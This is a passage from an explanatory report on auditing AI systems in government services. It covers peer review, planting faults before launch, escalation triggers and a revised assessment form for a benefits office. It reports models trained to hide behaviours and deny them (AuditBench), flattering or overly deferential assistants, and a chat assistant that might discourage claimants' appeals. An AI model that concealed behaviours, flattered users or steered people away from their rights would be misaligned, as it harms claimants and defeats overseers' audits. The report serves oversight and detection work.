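An assessment of the tool by itself would have been the same in all three cases, but the tool's risks depend heavily on a choice that the municipality makes and the vendor may never hear about.

Three months later, staff said that the municipality had added formal checkpoints and documentation routines to its hiring. They had found the exercise demanding but constructive. The evidence comes from one organisation, and nobody measured whether the diagrams had uncovered more faults than an ordinary assessment would have. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm, which was paid for the assessment but not for the research.

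The claims manager can draw a simpler diagram in an afternoon. For the flagging model, the diagram runs from claim to score, flag, caseworker's review and payment. At each step she writes down what the person sees, whether they can overrule the model, and who keeps a record. The assistant's diagram has a gap, because the claimant decides whether to appeal after the chat and nobody connects that decision with the conversation. The owner can notice this gap herself, but she may need a specialist to link the chat and appeal records.

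### Facilitators, developers and outside reviewers

A facilitator's first job is to cut the number of questions. Kawakami and colleagues list 52 questions on goals and intended use alone, and recommend starting with 19. The facilitator also turns each question that nobody can answer into a task, and records the main arguments against the group's recommendation. Some front-line workers wanted to meet alone first and then present a joint view, which might suit caseworkers who think a manager's target is doing harm. The agencies involved planned to pilot the guidebook, so it is good evidence of what such people want to discuss, but not of whether the discussion prevents failures. The supervised Dutch groups did find problems, taking 20 to 40 staff hours each.

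Developers helped in those discussions but may charge to attend, so the buyer should settle the terms of their attendance in the contract. One city in the study by Johnson and colleagues had trouble reaching its vendor and then found that its contract allowed only five support calls.

Canada requires independent peer review at Level II and above. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) suggests allowing one to three months. Reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant experience and must disclose conflicts of interest. They first check the answers on the assessment form and the impact level. If the form needs correcting, they should not continue until the department has dealt with the discrepancies. The report and the department's response go to the senior official in charge of the programme before launch. At Level IV,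 the department needs at least two independent reports.

This is a sensible remedy for an owner's mistakes, but it has a large gap. If unknown answers lower a project's score to Level I, the project gets no reviewer, so nobody independent checks whether it belongs there. Reviewers also do not have to reproduce the system's results, and they get access to the model only "where possible", so a review could consist mostly of reading documents the vendor wrote.

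We don't know how many faults such reviewers find. The closest measurement comes from medical journals. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal approached 607 reviewers and gave them three papers, each with nine major errors added by the researchers. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages from 2.58 to about 3, depending on the paper. Canadian reviewers have more time and can question the developers, so they may well do better.

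Training reviewers seems to help less than giving them a specific list. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training, though results varied widely between trials. But in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers with a structured tool detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process. Noticing that a paper omits something is probably easier than noticing that a system has the wrong goal, so a list will help most with the parts of an assessment that an owner has left out.

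### Planting failures before launch

A tester can also put a known fault into a copy of the system and see whether the office's checks catch it. For the assistant, this could be an instruction to play down appeals. For the flagging model, the tester could record some weekly incomes as monthly ones. The owner supplies realistic situations and the correct answers, and the tester runs the situations hundreds of times with different wording. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) divides the work similarly, letting clinicians, teachers and lawyers propose tests without knowing how to build them.

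In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted failures on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool.

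The agent could reliably identify flattery just by chatting with the model, but it identified models that deferred to users this way in only 17 of 64 runs. When it could read summaries of longer automated conversations, it identified them in 41 of 64. An owner who already suspects her assistant of agreeing too readily can test it with paired questions, but an owner facing a new fault, like the agent, will not know what to look for.

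These percentages are a rough guide at best. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have surpassed. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool worked in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned a behaviour from written descriptions, but much less often on those that had learned it from examples. A run also counted as a success even if nine of the ten guesses were wrong. An office that had to investigate ten suspicions to find one fault would lose patience, so its own test should include copies with nothing wrong.

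### Deciding in advance when to escalate

A written trigger states which result requires action, who must act and how soon. A trigger might not have stopped OpenAI from launching its flattering update or New York City from keeping its chatbot online, but someone would have had to overrule it openly. The benefits office could start with these triggers.

| What happens | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
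| A caseworker reports one wrong or missing appeal deadline | Owner | Reads 20 similar chats by the next working day |
| Ten or fewer of 50 flags are right | Owner and analyst | Check for rule changes, import errors and vendor updates within a week |
| The vendor changes either system | Tester | Reruns the saved claims and questions before the office relies on the new version |
| The 20 chats contain another wrong or missing deadline | Person with authority to stop the assistant | Switches it off that day and contacts the claimants affected |

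The numbers are judgements, and the owner should revise them if they cause too many alarms. At the rates calculated earlier, a monthly check of 50 flags would raise about one false alarm a year. That seems acceptable for a check that takes an analyst a few hours, but 20 such triggers would raise about 20 false alarms a year, which is more than the office could handle.

### A revised form for the benefits office

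The form below has six items. The owner drafts every answer, but the vendor must confirm the facts about training and updates, and an analyst should check the sampling plan.

| Item | Weak answer | Adequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and proxy | "The assistant will improve customer service. Target: 70% of chats resolved." | "Claimants should get a correct answer they can act on. 'Resolved' also counts people who give up. Each quarter a caseworker will try to reach 100 people with resolved chats and report how many got help and how many did not answer. The vendor's targets will not include the results." |
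| Conditions that would invalidate the model | "The vendor will retrain the model as needed." | "The vendor tested the model on claims from this city when 5% were overpaid. We will test it again before any change to the income rules, after a layoff of more than 200 people, and after any vendor update." |
| Transcript review | "Staff will monitor chats for inappropriate content." | "Each month two caseworkers will separately read 100 chats that mention appeals and 20 chosen at random, from both the website and the app. They will record whether the assistant gave the deadline, explained how to appeal and gave any reason to do so." |
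| Sampling plan | "We will review performance regularly." | "We will check the first 50 flags each month and investigate if ten or fewer are right. Once a year, and after any rule change, we will also review 450 random unflagged claims." |
| Unknown answers | "Training method: unknown (proprietary)." | "We do not know whether the vendor rewards the assistant for avoiding calls. We asked on 3 March and need an answer by 17 March. Without one, the assistant will not answer questions about appeals unless the director accepts the risk in writing." |
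| Authority to stop the system | "The project board will take appropriate action." | "The claims manager can switch off either system without the vendor's approval, and her deputy can when she is away. They practised on 1 May. Calls will go to the phone team." |

A new manager could not tell from the weak answers what to do next, even though they are not false and some would earn full marks for completeness.

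The second item is based on a practice of self-driving car developers, who specify the conditions in which a car should work properly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes doing this for AI systems generally and calls the specification an operational design domain. An owner can list the conditions in which her service operates, but only the developer can say which of them the tests covered.

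The fifth item reverses the Canadian rule that gives an unknown answer the lowest score. An unknown answer instead restricts what the system may do until somebody finds the answer or a named person accepts the risk. The director could still sign without thinking, but if the assistant later discouraged appeals, it would be clear who had known that the question was open.

The transcript review takes the most time of the routine items. At five minutes a chat, two caseworkers would spend a total of 20 hours a month each reading the same 120 chats. If an office cannot spare that time, the second caseworker could read only 30 of them, which is enough to reveal serious disagreement about what the assistant should have said.

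### When specialists are scarce or vendors refuse

The form depends on the owner finding an analyst and a tester. Officials at all five federal agencies in GAO's 2026 review said limited access to technical experts made buying AI harder. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, staff buying a system to help process benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. GAO chose some of the five because their AI purchasing was relatively mature, so a city benefits office probably has even less access to experts.

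This is a reason to ration specialists' time rather than give their questions to the owner. The benefits office might need about ten days of an analyst's time in the first year to question the vendor, plant a few failures and set up the samples. If that guess is roughly right, one analyst could serve about 20 such offices. A shared analyst would also remember what went wrong at other offices. Veterans Affairs abandoned a tool for detecting suicide risk in survey answers without recording what it had learned, although it had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

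Vendors' refusals are harder to overcome. In one city described by Johnson and colleagues, an IT director used her power under city policy to reject a product because the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary". Reviewers in other cities had no such power, and many purchases went ahead. Governments also get many AI tools for free, on a purchasing card or under another government's contract, so nobody negotiates terms for them. FEMA officials used an existing contract to save time, then found that they could not require the vendor to test the product after the award.

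The office should therefore require its form before anyone uses a system, regardless of the system's price. Where possible, it should also use checks that don't depend on vendor disclosure, such as paired questions, reviewed flags and follow-up calls. Federal purchasing guidance cited by GAO recommends testing on data that the vendor cannot access and that resembles real use. Even when a vendor answers questions, the owner may need help interpreting the answers. One city's privacy manager knew to ask for R-squared, a measure of how well a model fits its data, but did not know what value would be good enough.

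Another objection is that any form, including this one, will turn into box-ticking. Requiring specific answers makes that harder but does not prevent it, since staff can copy last month's numbers. A reviewer can pick a few of the promised checks and ask to see the results. If staff have skipped three of ten checks, a random pick of two will include a skipped one about 53% of the time, and a random pick of four about 83% of the time. This takes less work than reading the whole file, and it is much harder for staff to pass just by writing well.

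Specialists also miss failures, as the journal reviewers did. Adding a specialist helps only if they catch failures the owner misses. Suppose a specialist who tests the system would find six of ten failures and the owner would find four. If the owner's four are all among the specialist's six, together they find only six. If their misses are unrelated, they find between seven and eight on average. The office should therefore choose a specialist who will test the system rather than read transcripts as the owner does. The two should also write down their findings before comparing them, or the owner may drop a good objection because the specialist did not raise it.

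### Measuring hits and false alarms

A colleague who has never met the owner should be able to use the finished assessment to run every check next month and know which results would require stopping the system. This would show that the document is usable, but not that its checks detect alignment failures. Expert ratings of how plausible or novel the listed risks are, like those in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), do not measure detection either.

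To measure detection, researchers could give system owners 40 bundles of monthly figures, complaints and transcripts from services like their own. Twenty would contain a planted failure, and the rest would have nothing wrong with the AI, though some of these should include harmless oddities such as a holiday dip in claims. Owners would say whether they would investigate each bundle, what they suspected and whom they would call. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests calibrating journal reviewers on test manuscripts in much the same way.

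Suppose an owner investigates 14 of the 20 faulty bundles and 4 of the 20 sound ones. Her hit rate is 70% and her false-alarm rate is 20%. With so few bundles, her true hit rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, and her true false-alarm rate from about 6% to 44%, so researchers would need to test many owners before drawing conclusions about owners in general. They could randomly give half the owners the revised form and half an ordinary one, and include a group of machine-learning specialists for comparison.

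Whether 70% and 20% are good enough depends on how often failures occur. If one month in 20 has a failure, then in 100 months this owner would catch three or four of the five failures and investigate 19 months with no failure. Only about 16% of her investigations would find a failure. That may be acceptable if an investigation means reading 20 chats, but not if it means suspending the service.

A similar test could measure how well owners anticipate failures. Owners would complete the form for a system they had not yet run, and people who had not seen their answers would choose which failures to plant. The score would be the share of planted failures that the owners' planned checks caught. The test would also include copies of the system with no planted failures, to count false alarms.

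Owners would probably do better in such tests than at work, because they would be expecting faults and half the bundles would contain one. To get a more realistic figure, an office could mix two or three altered reports into a year of real ones. The owner would have to agree to this in advance without being told which months would be affected, and someone would have to reveal each planted fault before she switched off a working service.
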